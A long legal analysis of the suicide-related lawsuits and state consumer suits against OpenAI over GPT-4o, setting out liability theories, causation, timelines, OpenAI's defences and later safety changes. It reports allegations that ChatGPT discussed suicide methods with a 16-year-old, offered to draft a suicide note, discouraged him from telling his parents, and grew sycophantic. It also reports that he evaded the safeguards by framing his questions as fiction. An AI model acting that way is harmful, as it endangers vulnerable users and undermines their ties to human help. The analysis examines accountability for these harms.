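Adam Raine's parents bring seven claims against OpenAI and Altman, and none of them requires proof that OpenAI rushed GPT-4o. Their lawyers at Edelson PC plead both strict product liability and negligence, each once for a design defect and once for failure to warn. A design defect is a fault in a product's design, rather than in how the maker produced one item. Failure to warn means the maker did not tell users about a risk it knew or could have known. The other three are a claim under California's Unfair Competition Law, a wrongful death claim for the parents' own loss, and a survival action, which lets them pursue claims Adam could have brought if he had lived. Kristie Carrier's lawyers plead the same seven claims.

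How much the rushed launch matters depends on the claim:

| Theory | What the plaintiff must prove about OpenAI's conduct | What a rushed launch adds |
|---|---|---|
| Design defect, strict liability | Nothing about its care or motives | Very little |
| Failure to warn, strict liability | Science at the time could have revealed the risk, and OpenAI gave no adequate warning | Little |
| Negligence | It took less care than a reasonable company would | A lot, if better testing would have found the fault |
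| Punitive damages | A senior person consciously disregarded the danger | A lot, if that person knew of this danger |
| Deception, in the state suits | It misled consumers | Some evidence that its safety claims were unfounded |

### Design defect

Under strict liability, a company can owe damages for a defective product no matter how careful it was. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the California Supreme Court gave plaintiffs two ways to prove that a product's design is defective.

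A product fails the consumer expectations test if it did not perform as safely as an ordinary user would expect when used in a way the maker intended or could reasonably foresee. The Raines can argue that no parent expects a homework helper to discuss suicide methods with a 16-year-old. OpenAI can cite *Soule v. General Motors* (1994), in which the same court limited this test to products whose safety people can judge from everyday experience. The case concerned how a car's parts should hold up in a collision, which ordinary drivers don't know. OpenAI could argue that ordinary users also don't know how safely a language model should perform after thousands of messages. That argument seems weak when a chatbot helps a teenager plan his death, but stronger when the complaint is that its replies were a little too agreeable.

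The risk-benefit test suits technical products better. Once the plaintiff shows that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Jurors consider how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what users would have lost. OpenAI would have to justify GPT-4o's memory, warm manner and offers to keep talking, and it could point to the many people who found them useful.

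The plaintiffs would need to show that a feasible alternative existed, and the Carrier complaint describes one, perhaps unintentionally. If ChatGPT answered Alice appropriately throughout 2024, as her mother's lawyers write, then OpenAI had already built and sold a safer version than the one she used in 2025.

To argue strict liability, the Raines could also cite OpenAI's improved scores on mental health tests in October 2025 as evidence that a safer design was possible. California's Evidence Code stops plaintiffs from using a later fix to prove negligence, but the state's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that this rule doesn't apply to strict liability. OpenAI could reply that the methods behind the improvement did not exist in 2024, or would not have worked on an older model.

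None of this depends on how long OpenAI tested GPT-4o, because a chatbot can be defective after a year of testing or free of defects after an afternoon. If the Raines took only this claim to trial, the judge might reasonably exclude evidence about the launch party.

### Failure to warn

Even the strict liability version of this claim requires that the risk was known or knowable, judged by the best scientific knowledge available when the company distributed the product. The California Supreme Court held this in *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case. The plaintiff must also show that ordinary users would not have recognised the danger and that the lack of a warning contributed to the harm.

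Proving that a risk was "knowable" is much easier than proving what the November plaintiffs' lawyers claimed in their press release. It doesn't require an internal memo or an overruled employee. OpenAI wrote in August 2024 that a model which remembers personal details could foster dependence, and Adam became a regular user the next month. OpenAI published this three months after the launch, but the plaintiffs can argue that its knowledge at the time of each conversation is what counts, because it runs ChatGPT on its own computers and supplies it again with every reply.

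It is harder to prove that a warning would have changed anything. A prominent notice that safeguards can weaken in long conversations might have led Adam's parents to look at how he was using ChatGPT. The argument is more difficult for Alice, who was a 24-year-old web developer. The Carrier lawyers write that she knew she was talking to a "non-sentient product" and felt the connection was real anyway. She would have learned nothing new from a reminder that ChatGPT was a machine, so the lawyers need to argue for a different warning, perhaps that its replies about suicide could become less safe over time.

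To prove the negligence version, the plaintiffs must show that OpenAI knew or reasonably should have known of the danger and that a reasonable company would have warned people. Testing matters more here because a company can't excuse its ignorance of a fault that a reasonable test would have found.

### Negligence and reasonable testing

In an ordinary negligence claim, jurors compare what the company did with what a reasonably careful company would have done. They weigh the likelihood and severity of the harm against the burden of preventing it. A manufacturer's duty of care includes reasonable inspection and testing, so the events of early May 2024 are directly relevant.

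The plaintiffs must identify the test that OpenAI should have run, since more time on the catastrophic-risk tests would not have protected Adam. A test in which someone pretends to be suicidal and keeps talking for several hundred messages might have protected him. The plaintiffs can argue that OpenAI already knew people sought advice about self-harm from its models, and that such a test would have been cheap for a company of its size. OpenAI can respond that no developer had a reliable test of this kind in spring 2024. Experts will probably disagree about that, and the answer matters more than whether the preparedness team had seven or nine days for testing.

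Four of the November suits rely on a different theory, negligence per se, under which a court presumes negligence if the defendant broke a law meant to prevent this sort of harm. In their petition, attached to San Francisco Superior Court's coordination order, the plaintiffs identify that law as California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The Shamblin family's lawyers also invoke the manslaughter statute. This theory avoids the question of whether OpenAI's testing was reasonable, but the plaintiffs must explain who acted deliberately when a program wrote the words.

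### Punitive damages and Altman's part

The allegation that OpenAI launched "despite internal warnings" matters most for punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. California's Civil Code requires clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, a higher standard than the usual "more likely than not". Malice includes despicable conduct with willful and conscious disregard for other people's safety. In a death case, plaintiffs generally must seek these damages through the survival action.

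Conscious disregard requires awareness of the danger. If safety staff asked for more time because they had not finished the cyberattack tests, an executive who refused did not thereby disregard a danger to suicidal teenagers. The lack of an internal warning about sycophancy is therefore a much bigger problem for the plaintiffs here than in the design defect claim.

A company owes punitive damages only if an officer, director or managing agent committed, authorised or approved the misconduct. Mira Murati was OpenAI's chief technology officer, so for the company's liability it may not matter whether she or Altman refused the request for more time. It matters a great deal for Altman's own liability, because in California a chief executive is personally liable for a company's wrongs if he directs or takes part in them, but not merely because of his job.

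Both families' lawyers seem to have had this rule in mind when they alleged that Altman personally overruled his safety staff. That would be enough if true, but the only published account of a refusal names Murati.

The emails that Altman received from apparently deluded users in March 2025 may be more useful to the plaintiffs. They gave him some notice of the model's effect on vulnerable people a few weeks before Adam died and more than three months before Alice did. The emails were about delusions, not suicide, but they show more awareness of the relevant danger than anything published about May 2024.

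### What the states have to prove

The nine states that have sued OpenAI don't have to show that GPT-4o killed anyone. Florida relies mainly on its Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act, under which a practice is deceptive if it would probably mislead a consumer acting reasonably. The state also alleges unfairness, meaning a substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that the product's benefits don't outweigh. It also calls ChatGPT a public nuisance and wants the court to order OpenAI to abate it.

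The Florida Attorney General's lawyers have only second-hand information about the launch, but that matters little for a deception claim, because the main evidence in such a claim is the company's public statements.

The lawyers begin with OpenAI's web page on parental controls, to which they respond, "Not so." They quote OpenAI's description of safety as "core to our mission" and reproduce its social media posts aimed at families. They object that advertisements in which ChatGPT helps to run a 2,000-acre farm and a family tamale business don't mention that it makes mistakes. They also cite Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket."

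Most of the dated examples come from 2025 and 2026, after the GPT-4o launch, and some come from after GPT-4o stopped being ChatGPT's default. Florida's lawyers use the launch as evidence that OpenAI cared little about safety, but they could drop that evidence and keep most of the claim. They allege, for example, that the free version has no age check, and that the parental controls OpenAI introduced in September 2025 do nothing unless a family links the child's account to a parent's. If that's right, a promise of safety for teenagers could mislead parents even if OpenAI had tested GPT-4o for a year.

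The eight states that sued in October 2026 make a similar case. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states accuse OpenAI of creating a false appearance of safety, partly through its largely abandoned nonprofit status, the 12+ and 13+ age ratings it claimed for its app, and its unfulfilled promise of computing power for safety research. The states also say that whistleblowers gave OpenAI reason to know of the dangers, and that the company hurried from one model to the next without enough testing.

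Jan Leike's complaint about computing power is more useful here than in the private suits. It bears on whether OpenAI kept a public promise, though it doesn't show that anyone warned the company about flattery. Even so, the states may struggle to show that consumers cared. Few parents can have chosen ChatGPT because OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to research on future AI systems; an age rating is more likely to have influenced them.

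OpenAI can also argue that some of its statements were too vague to mislead anyone. Courts often treat a company's general praise of its own product as opinion. That may cover a statement that safety is central to its mission, but it would not cover a specific claim about what a parental control does.

The states' laws and claims also differ. Montana adds a claim under its privacy law, and Iowa has a separate count, unrelated to GPT-4o, over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. Counting Florida, nine state courts will consider much of the same material and may reach different conclusions.

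Florida is also suing Altman personally, alleging that he "actively and personally participated in creating, directing, delivering, or approving" the deceptive conduct. That may be easier to prove than a claim that he cut short a test, because he made some of the disputed statements himself.

### How causation works

The private plaintiffs must prove that OpenAI's conduct caused a particular person's injury. In California, the conduct must be a "substantial factor" in the harm, which means more than a remote or trivial one, but it need not be the only cause. Conduct doesn't normally count if the same harm would have happened without it.

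Causation is harder to prove when the death was a suicide. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeal court held that a negligent defendant can be liable if the injury produced a mental state in which the person could not control the impulse to die. If the person could have controlled it, the suicide ordinarily breaks the chain of causation. The plaintiffs can argue that this rule, which comes from an era of accidents and physical injuries, fits poorly where the product itself allegedly encouraged the suicide. OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death and says that he had suicidal thoughts for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

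The dates below come from the two families' complaints and OpenAI's published history of the model. They show which version each person was probably using.

| Date | ChatGPT | Adam Raine | Alice Carrier |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 | | Starts with technical questions |
| March 2024 | Before GPT-4o | | Says she wants to die; ChatGPT urges her to seek help |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o launches | | GPT-4o becomes her default |
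| September 2024 | GPT-4o, already updated | Starts regular use, mostly for schoolwork | Replies remain appropriate |
| Late autumn 2024 | November update | Confides distress and suicidal thoughts | Replies remain appropriate |
| January 2025 | January update | ChatGPT has begun to discuss suicide methods | Mentions self-harm; ChatGPT encourages human contact |
| Late March 2025 | The version known as GG | Discussions of suicide continue | |
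| 11 April 2025 | GG | Dies | |
| 17 April 2025 | GG | | Asks about suicide methods |
| 24–29 April 2025 | OpenAI releases and withdraws the sycophantic update | | Her lawyers describe a more servile tone |
| 2 July 2025 | GPT-4o after further updates | | Dies |

### What Adam's timeline implies

Adam died 13 days before OpenAI began releasing the sycophantic update, so it can't have contributed to his death. The Raines can use the update to show that OpenAI's release process was poor, but they have to look for the fault in an earlier version.

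The Raines have some evidence that the fault existed by late 2024. When Adam wrote that he felt no happiness, ChatGPT explained emotional numbness and asked if he wanted to explore his feelings. When he said he found it calming to know that he could kill himself, it told him that many anxious people take comfort in such thoughts. Edelson PC argues that a trusted person would have urged him to get professional help. These replies came months before GG, so the Raines don't have to blame only the spring 2025 versions.

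But the replies came about six months after the launch, and Adam was not a regular user until September. His conversations therefore cannot be used to compare GPT-4o with the model before it, or the launch version with later versions.

To blame Adam's death on the short test in May, the Raines need to show that with more time, OpenAI would have tested long conversations with distressed users, that the tests would have exposed the fault, that OpenAI would have fixed it, and that the fix would have survived every update until Adam's last months. If each of these had an 80% chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 41%. That estimate leaves out whether safer replies would have saved him.

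Jurors don't multiply probabilities like this, and the 80% is invented, but the arithmetic shows how a story can be plausible at every step and still fall short of "more likely than not". The strict liability claim for design defect doesn't depend on that chain. It requires the Raines to show only that the version Adam used was defective and that the defect was a substantial factor in his death, regardless of what OpenAI tested the year before.

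### What Alice's timeline implies

Alice used ChatGPT before and after the launch, so her chats, unlike Adam's, allow a before-and-after comparison. That comparison is a problem for a claim about the May 2024 launch. In March 2024, on an older model, she asked how to deal with suicidal thoughts, and ChatGPT suggested someone she trusted, a crisis line, therapy and a safety plan. Two months later GPT-4o became her default, and according to her mother's lawyers, ChatGPT "continued to reply appropriately" until later updates changed it.

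Even in January 2025, when she told GPT-4o that she wanted to hurt herself, its answer was "fairly neutral" and appropriately encouraged human connection, according to the lawyers. They say GPT-4o changed over the following weeks, when it began analysing the people in her life and drafting messages to her partner.

On this account, the launch version did not harm Alice. The same lawyers still allege that Altman rushed GPT-4o to market, and that OpenAI's "ambition to dominate the market cost Alice her life". The rushed launch could have contributed to her death only if it started something that did harm much later, such as a habit of releasing versions without testing their effect on users.

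The Carriers would have a better claim if they argued that OpenAI negligently released the 2025 updates. OpenAI has admitted that it had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025, which would be good evidence. The Raines could make the same argument about the updates that reached Adam. However, the argument would be less dramatic, because it would concern a year of routine releases instead of a single week.

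Alice's chats are also a problem for the Raines. Edelson PC says ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide until OpenAI changed its instructions in May 2024. But in March 2024 it discussed suicide with Alice and directed her to sources of help. One user's chats can't establish what ChatGPT usually did, but they are evidence against an absolute rule of refusal.

The two complaints also describe ChatGPT behaving very differently in January 2025. It was encouraging Alice to seek human contact, but had begun to discuss suicide methods with Adam. They were probably using the same version, or versions only weeks apart. OpenAI could argue that this shows the product was sound and that the difference lay in what each user asked for. The plaintiffs could answer that the difference is consistent with a safeguard that fails unpredictably or after heavy use, in which case a jury couldn't judge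 the design from a few good replies.

Another plaintiff might still have a case centred on the launch. McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025) reports that Zane Shamblin's parents allege ChatGPT caused his mental illness and suicide after its upgrade to GPT-4o. If his chats changed noticeably in May 2024, they would be better evidence about the launch than either Adam's or Alice's.

In their petition for coordination, the November plaintiffs' lawyers dated the deaths and harms in the first eight cases to "in or after April 2025", at least eleven months after the launch. The statement helped them show that the cases belonged together, but it also focused attention on later versions of GPT-4o.

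### Rulings on products, speech and immunity

The plaintiffs' strict product liability claims can succeed only if ChatGPT counts as a product. The most relevant ruling comes from a case against Character.AI, which makes chatbots that play characters. Megan Garcia sued the company after her son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. According to *Judge* (Mealey's, 2025), a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the case on 21 May 2025 and held that the chatbot was a product under Florida law.

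The judge limited that holding to claims about defects in the app, not the ideas and expressions in it. Either side could use this distinction in the families' lawsuits against OpenAI. Memory and the lack of an age check look like features of an app, but a sentence that tells a suicidal person she is right to feel hopeless looks more like expression, though the plaintiffs would say the design produced it.

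Character.AI also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covered its chatbot's output. The judge rejected that argument "at least for now", according to The Star's *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots* (2025), an Associated Press story. Mealey's reported that she found the output unprotected, which is less accurate because she was deciding only whether the case could go forward.

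Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) adds that the judge also let a claim under Florida's deceptive practices law proceed but dismissed one for intentional infliction of emotional distress. The ruling on deceptive practices is encouraging for Florida's attorney general, who relies on the same statute. But a federal trial judge's reading of Florida law doesn't bind Florida's courts, let alone California's.

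The free-speech question has since come up in another case against OpenAI. The widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it. OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss her suit, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October 2026 she replied that the First Amendment did not protect the company from her claims, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. Her case concerns violence against third parties, so a ruling in it might not settle the suicide cases.

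Platform immunity is a separate issue under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act (1996), which protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provides. This protection fits ChatGPT less well than a social network that hosts a user's post, because OpenAI's own model writes the replies. A defendant might still argue that the model only rearranges what users and other writers have supplied. The Character.AI ruling did not resolve this question, because the defendants there had relied on free speech.

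### Where the cases stand in December 2026

On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated the first twelve California cases, finding them complex and suitable for coordination, and recommended San Francisco as the site. He did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product or whether GPT-4o was defective. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the cases as applying traditional product liability theories to a new technology.

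Murphy also paused the cases until a coordination trial judge took over. During the pause, nobody could file discovery motions or continue with challenges to the complaints, though both sides still had to discuss any disputes over discovery already under way. The order set no trial date. Judge Ethan Schulman has since taken over the cases. On 1 December 2026, KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco* said the families were learning whether the law could hold OpenAI responsible at all.

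The November plaintiffs' lawyers estimated that preparing just the first eight cases would require deposing at least 20 people at the company, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and would involve terabytes of documents. Discovery matters more to the claim about May 2024 than any ruling so far, because the people who scheduled the tests and read the results may have to testify about them.

In a related federal case, the estate of Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, sued OpenAI in December 2025. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reported that in April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg ruled that the California cases were no reason to dismiss or pause the suit. He decided only that the two cases could proceed at the same time.

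But his reasoning bears on causation. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes him as writing that whether the model encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death was "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it did so in a way that caused her son's suicide. Both deaths followed one man's conversations with one chatbot. If even they raise different questions, a finding about Adam's chats will not settle what happened to Alice.

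In late September 2026, Florida's attorney general asked the court to stop OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to minors and from developing models without third-party guardrails, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. Such an order would govern OpenAI's current and future products, and the state could win it without proving anything about a model OpenAI has already withdrawn.

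California courts can coordinate cases without trying them all together. The plaintiffs' lawyers cited a 1992 appeal court decision on 600 breast implant cases involving different implants from different makers. The court let one judge manage the preparation and separate the cases where necessary. Schulman could group the ChatGPT cases by the version each person used. If he tried a case like Alice's first, the jury would hear mostly about the 2025 updates. In a case that began in the summer of 2024, the jury would hear much more about the launch version and the week of tests before it.

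## How OpenAI has answered in court and in its product

OpenAI and Altman answered the Raines' suit on 25 November 2025, three months after the family filed it. An answer is a defendant's formal response to a complaint and, like the complaint, isn't evidence. They entered a general denial, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen’s Suicide*. In California, a defendant who enters a general denial disputes every allegation at once without explaining what is wrong with any of them. The denial therefore covers all five propositions about GPT-4o but doesn't address them individually, so the specific defences are more informative.

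### The defences in the Raine case

OpenAI's central defence is that Adam's death "was not caused by ChatGPT". According to Insurance Journal (2025), its lawyers wrote that Adam had told ChatGPT about significant risk factors for self-harm, including recurring suicidal thoughts, dating back several years before he first used it. They also cited a history of depression and a medication that can worsen suicidal thoughts.

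Jay Edelson, the Raines' lead lawyer, replied that OpenAI and Altman "have no explanation for the last hours of Adam's life". He said ChatGPT had encouraged Adam in those hours and then offered to write a suicide note. NBC News reported his reply in *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*.

California law allows damages for making an existing condition worse, so Adam's history doesn't defeat the case by itself. It helps OpenAI if jurors conclude from it that he would have died anyway. It could also help the Raines, who argue that GPT-4o was especially dangerous to vulnerable people.

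OpenAI's lawyers also wrote that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, over roughly nine months of use according to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*. His parents had acknowledged in their complaint that ChatGPT gave him a crisis number several times, but said he easily got past the warnings by giving a harmless reason for his questions, such as inventing a character. OpenAI's lawyers describe this as circumventing its safeguards, but the safeguards were weak if a 16-year-old could get past them with a simple excuse.

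The number of referrals means little unless we know how often Adam needed one. Edelson PC allege that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm. If every referral were a reply to a flagged message, 100 referrals would cover about 27% of them. The transcripts should show the actual proportion, and whether referrals became rarer as the conversations grew longer.

OpenAI's lawyers also blamed the "failure of others to respond to his obvious signs of distress". According to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025), they wrote that shortly before his death, Adam told ChatGPT he had repeatedly reached out to people, including some he trusted. Edelson said OpenAI was trying to "find fault in everyone else", and that ChatGPT had advised Adam not to tell his parents about his suicidal thoughts. Calling the distress "obvious" could hurt OpenAI,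 because Adam was describing it to ChatGPT.

OpenAI's last main defence relies on its terms of use, which require users under 18 to have a parent's consent and forbid anyone to use ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or to bypass its protections. OpenAI argued that any harm came at least partly from Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use". Edelson called it amazing that OpenAI accused Adam of breaking the terms "by engaging with ChatGPT in the very way it was programmed to act".

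In California, misuse generally defeats a product liability claim only if the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI will struggle to meet that test, because in March 2023 it listed advice on self-harm among the harmful content people could get from GPT-4. Foreseeable misuse can still reduce what OpenAI has to pay. In *Daly v. General Motors* (1978), the California Supreme Court let juries reduce damages by the user's share of the fault, even under strict liability.

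OpenAI also cited a clause in which users accept that they use ChatGPT "at your sole risk". This looks like its weakest argument. The California Supreme Court held in *Vandermark v. Ford Motor* (1964) that a seller's contractual limits on liability did not protect it from strict liability for injuries. California also lets minors withdraw from most contracts, and if a minor dies, the heirs can withdraw instead.

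OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), published the day the company filed its answer, offered the Raines sympathy but said their original complaint had included "selective portions of his chats that require more context". OpenAI submitted the transcripts to the court under seal. On 17 December it added that the family had chosen to keep only some of them sealed. If the court agrees, the public will be able to check some of each side's selections.

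### The claim of mental health testing

According to the NBC report, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before release. Edelson replied that OpenAI had ignored the evidence that it rushed the model to market "without full testing".

OpenAI's publications make "thorough" hard to accept. The only mental health result in GPT-4o's system card is a perfect score on self-harm, and in August 2025 the company was still working on better benchmarks for emotional distress.

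OpenAI may have run other tests that it never published. If one from spring 2024 simulated long conversations with a suicidal user, it would seriously damage the Raines' negligence claim. If the company meant only its existing self-harm test, the Raines can cite GPT-4o's later score of 73.5% on a harder test.

Even if GPT-4o was safe when it launched in May 2024, that might not help OpenAI much. If later updates made the model dangerous, the plaintiffs can ask how OpenAI tested those updates. The company has already admitted that it had no release test for sycophancy in April 2025.

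The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports that in late 2025 an OpenAI developer called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning that its behaviour did not match its developers' intentions well enough. This was one employee's opinion, not a company admission, but it is far less flattering than OpenAI's answer in court.

### Later filings and the state suits

San Francisco Superior Court took OpenAI's request to pause the California litigation off its calendar because the coordination order of February 2026 had already imposed a pause. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asked people "to reserve judgment", saying that the first filings in such cases often leave out relevant facts.

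OpenAI has since relied more on arguments about legal categories. In the coordinated cases, it described ChatGPT as a "software based service" and not a product. National Law Review wrote that this would be decisive if a court agreed. That is true of the product liability claims, but the negligence claims don't depend on ChatGPT being a product. OpenAI also argues that Section 230 bars the Raines' claims. National Law Review wrote that AI companies were highly unlikely to win that argument, because plaintiffs increasingly target design features.

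OpenAI makes a similar argument in the Florida State University shooting suits. According to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, it told the federal court that it can't be held liable when a criminal misuses factual answers and that it could not have known what the gunman planned. It also again denied that ChatGPT is a product. The arguments about misuse and foreknowledge don't apply as easily to Adam's case, because his parents complain about encouragement as well as information, and he told ChatGPT that he was suicidal.

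OpenAI has given a much more specific answer to another accusation that it overruled safety staff, which was not about GPT-4o. In September 2026, people who had been present at a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, filed thirty complaints alleging that OpenAI's public relations executives overrode its safety team's recommendation to report the shooter's account to the police. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs had been involved in the decision (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*).

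Edelson represents these plaintiffs as well as the Raines. The Tumbler Ridge complaints name the people who supposedly made the decision, but only "on information and belief", as the Raines' lawyers do when they plead events inside OpenAI. Kwon's reply is a reason for caution about both. But OpenAI's statement on the Raine case did not similarly deny that Altman overruled safety staff in May 2024. That omission is only weak evidence that he did, because companies often avoid discussing a pending case in detail.

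OpenAI responded to the eight states that sued it in October 2026 mostly by describing its current product. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, listed parental controls, break reminders and age-appropriate protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). In the full statement, which appears in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI calls its protections for young users "industry-leading" and says that "no system can be perfect". OpenAI introduced the parental controls and break reminders more than a year after it launched GPT-4o, so they are not evidence that its earlier promises of safety were accurate.

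The table compares the five propositions with what OpenAI has said about each, in court or in public.

| Proposition | OpenAI's response | Position |
|---|---|---|
| It moved the launch forward to beat Google | It told Fortune that only its safety and readiness processes set release dates | Denied |
| It cut the safety tests short | It said it "didn't cut corners", though the launch was stressful, and told the court that mental health testing was thorough | Denied, though a staff member called the timing "squeezed" |
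| Management overruled safety staff | It made a general denial in court and told Fortune that its process was "deliberate and empirical" | No specific answer |
| Staff had warned of sycophancy before the launch | It said it had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", without saying when this began | No specific answer |
| It built GPT-4o to seem human and hold attention | It denied aiming to hold attention but admitted that it had relied too much on short-term feedback in April 2025 | Motive denied, sycophancy in one update admitted |

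### What OpenAI changed in ChatGPT

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT considerably since the summer of 2025:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default |
| 12 August 2025 | GPT-4o returns to the model menu for all paying users |
| September 2025 | OpenAI starts testing a system that sends sensitive messages to other models |
| 29 September 2025 | Parental controls |
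| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 update on emotional distress |
| 20 January 2026 | Age prediction begins rolling out |
| 13 February 2026 | GPT-4o leaves ChatGPT |
| August 2026 | ChatGPT for Teens |

OpenAI first withdrew GPT-4o for less than a week. After people complained that they had lost something like a friend, Altman promised on 8 August to bring it back for paying users, and four days later all of them could select it. OpenAI had already written on 4 August that GPT-4o sometimes failed to recognise delusion or emotional dependency.

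The new routing system reduced that risk. When it detects signs of acute distress, it can send a message to a reasoning model, which takes longer to reply, even if the user has chosen GPT-4o. Some paying users protested in late September when they noticed the switch. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that the system routed each message separately and that the switch was temporary.

Parental controls let a parent link their account to a teenager's. The parent can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, turn off memory and voice, and receive an alert if OpenAI detects a possible risk of self-harm. Memory and constant availability are among the features the Raines' lawyers say made Adam dependent. The teenager must accept the link for the controls to work and can later undo it, though the parent is notified.

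Age prediction is meant to cover teenagers whose parents have not set up parental controls. OpenAI estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as the times of day they are active and how long they have had the account. It applies stricter settings to users it places in the under-18 group, and adults placed there by mistake can prove their age. When Altman described the plan in September 2025, he said ChatGPT would not discuss suicide with teenagers "even in a creative writing setting". Two months later, OpenAI's lawyers blamed Adam for getting past its safeguards. His parents say he did so by using creative writing as an excuse.

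In February 2026 OpenAI said it would soon let adults choose a trusted contact whom ChatGPT could notify if the user seemed to need support. This would come closer than a crisis number to what some clinicians want, because it involves someone who knows the user.

OpenAI announced GPT-4o's final withdrawal on 29 January 2026, five days before the California court joined the cases. It said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now had the warmth people liked. It did not cite safety, so the plaintiffs can't treat the withdrawal as an admission that GPT-4o was defective, even if the lawsuits contributed to it. The withdrawal at first applied only to ChatGPT, and developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's API.

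### How many users showed signs of distress

On 27 October 2025, OpenAI published its first estimates of how often ChatGPT users show signs of a serious mental health problem. The third column below shows OpenAI's percentages applied to 800 million weekly users, the total Altman gave earlier that month.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Approximate number | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
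| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The message figure for suicide is broader than the user figure because it also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The groups may overlap, so the three numbers shouldn't be added together. OpenAI also warned that such conversations are rare and hard to detect, so a small change in method could change the estimates a lot.

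These figures don't show how many people ChatGPT harmed. About 5% of American adults say they seriously considered suicide in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will have many who are suicidal. The estimates also date from the months after GPT-5 became the default, and OpenAI published no earlier ones for comparison, so they can't confirm the Raines' allegation that such conversations rose steeply after May 2024.

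Even a small failure rate could affect many people. If ChatGPT responded badly to just 1% of the people showing explicit signs of suicidal planning, that would be about 12,000 people a week.

### How much better GPT-5 was

OpenAI also compared the October version of GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations and judged whether each fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted.

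| Subject | Replies reviewed | Fewer unwanted replies than GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other mental health problems | 677 | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 630 | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 507 | 42% |

These are relative reductions, and OpenAI didn't publish the failure rates behind them. If GPT-4o had failed on 40% of the suicide conversations, a 52% reduction would leave GPT-5 failing on about 19%, which would still be alarming. If GPT-4o had failed on 10%, GPT-5 would fail on about 5%.

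The grading has other limits. OpenAI recruited the experts and wrote the standard, and the experts agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time. The company chose hard conversations, so the results don't describe ordinary use. They also don't identify a fault in GPT-4o at launch, since OpenAI had been updating the model for more than a year by the time of the grading.

The clinicians' figures are the better guide to how far OpenAI had improved on the model in the lawsuits, because they compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o. OpenAI's automated tests showed larger reductions in unacceptable replies, but they compared the August and October versions of GPT-5. On suicide and self-harm, the share of acceptable replies rose from 77% to 91% between those versions, so unacceptable replies fell by about 61%. On the wider mental health test, unacceptable replies fell by about 90%.

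OpenAI also reported that its latest models were more than 95% reliable in a new set of long, difficult conversations. This type of test was the most relevant to Adam's chats, and it came more than six months after his death.

### What later fixes can prove

The plaintiffs will want to tell jurors about all these changes, but California's Evidence Code bars the use of later fixes to prove negligence. The rule is meant to keep companies from delaying repairs for fear of helping the people who sue them.

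*Ault v. International Harvester* exempted strict liability from this rule. James Ault blamed an accident on an aluminium gearbox. The manufacturer later switched to a stronger metal, and the California Supreme Court let jurors hear about the switch. It reasoned that a mass producer would not leave a dangerous product unimproved just to keep such evidence out of court, because more injuries would bring more lawsuits. In *Schelbauer v. Butler Manufacturing* (1984), the court extended the exemption to strict liability claims for failure to warn.

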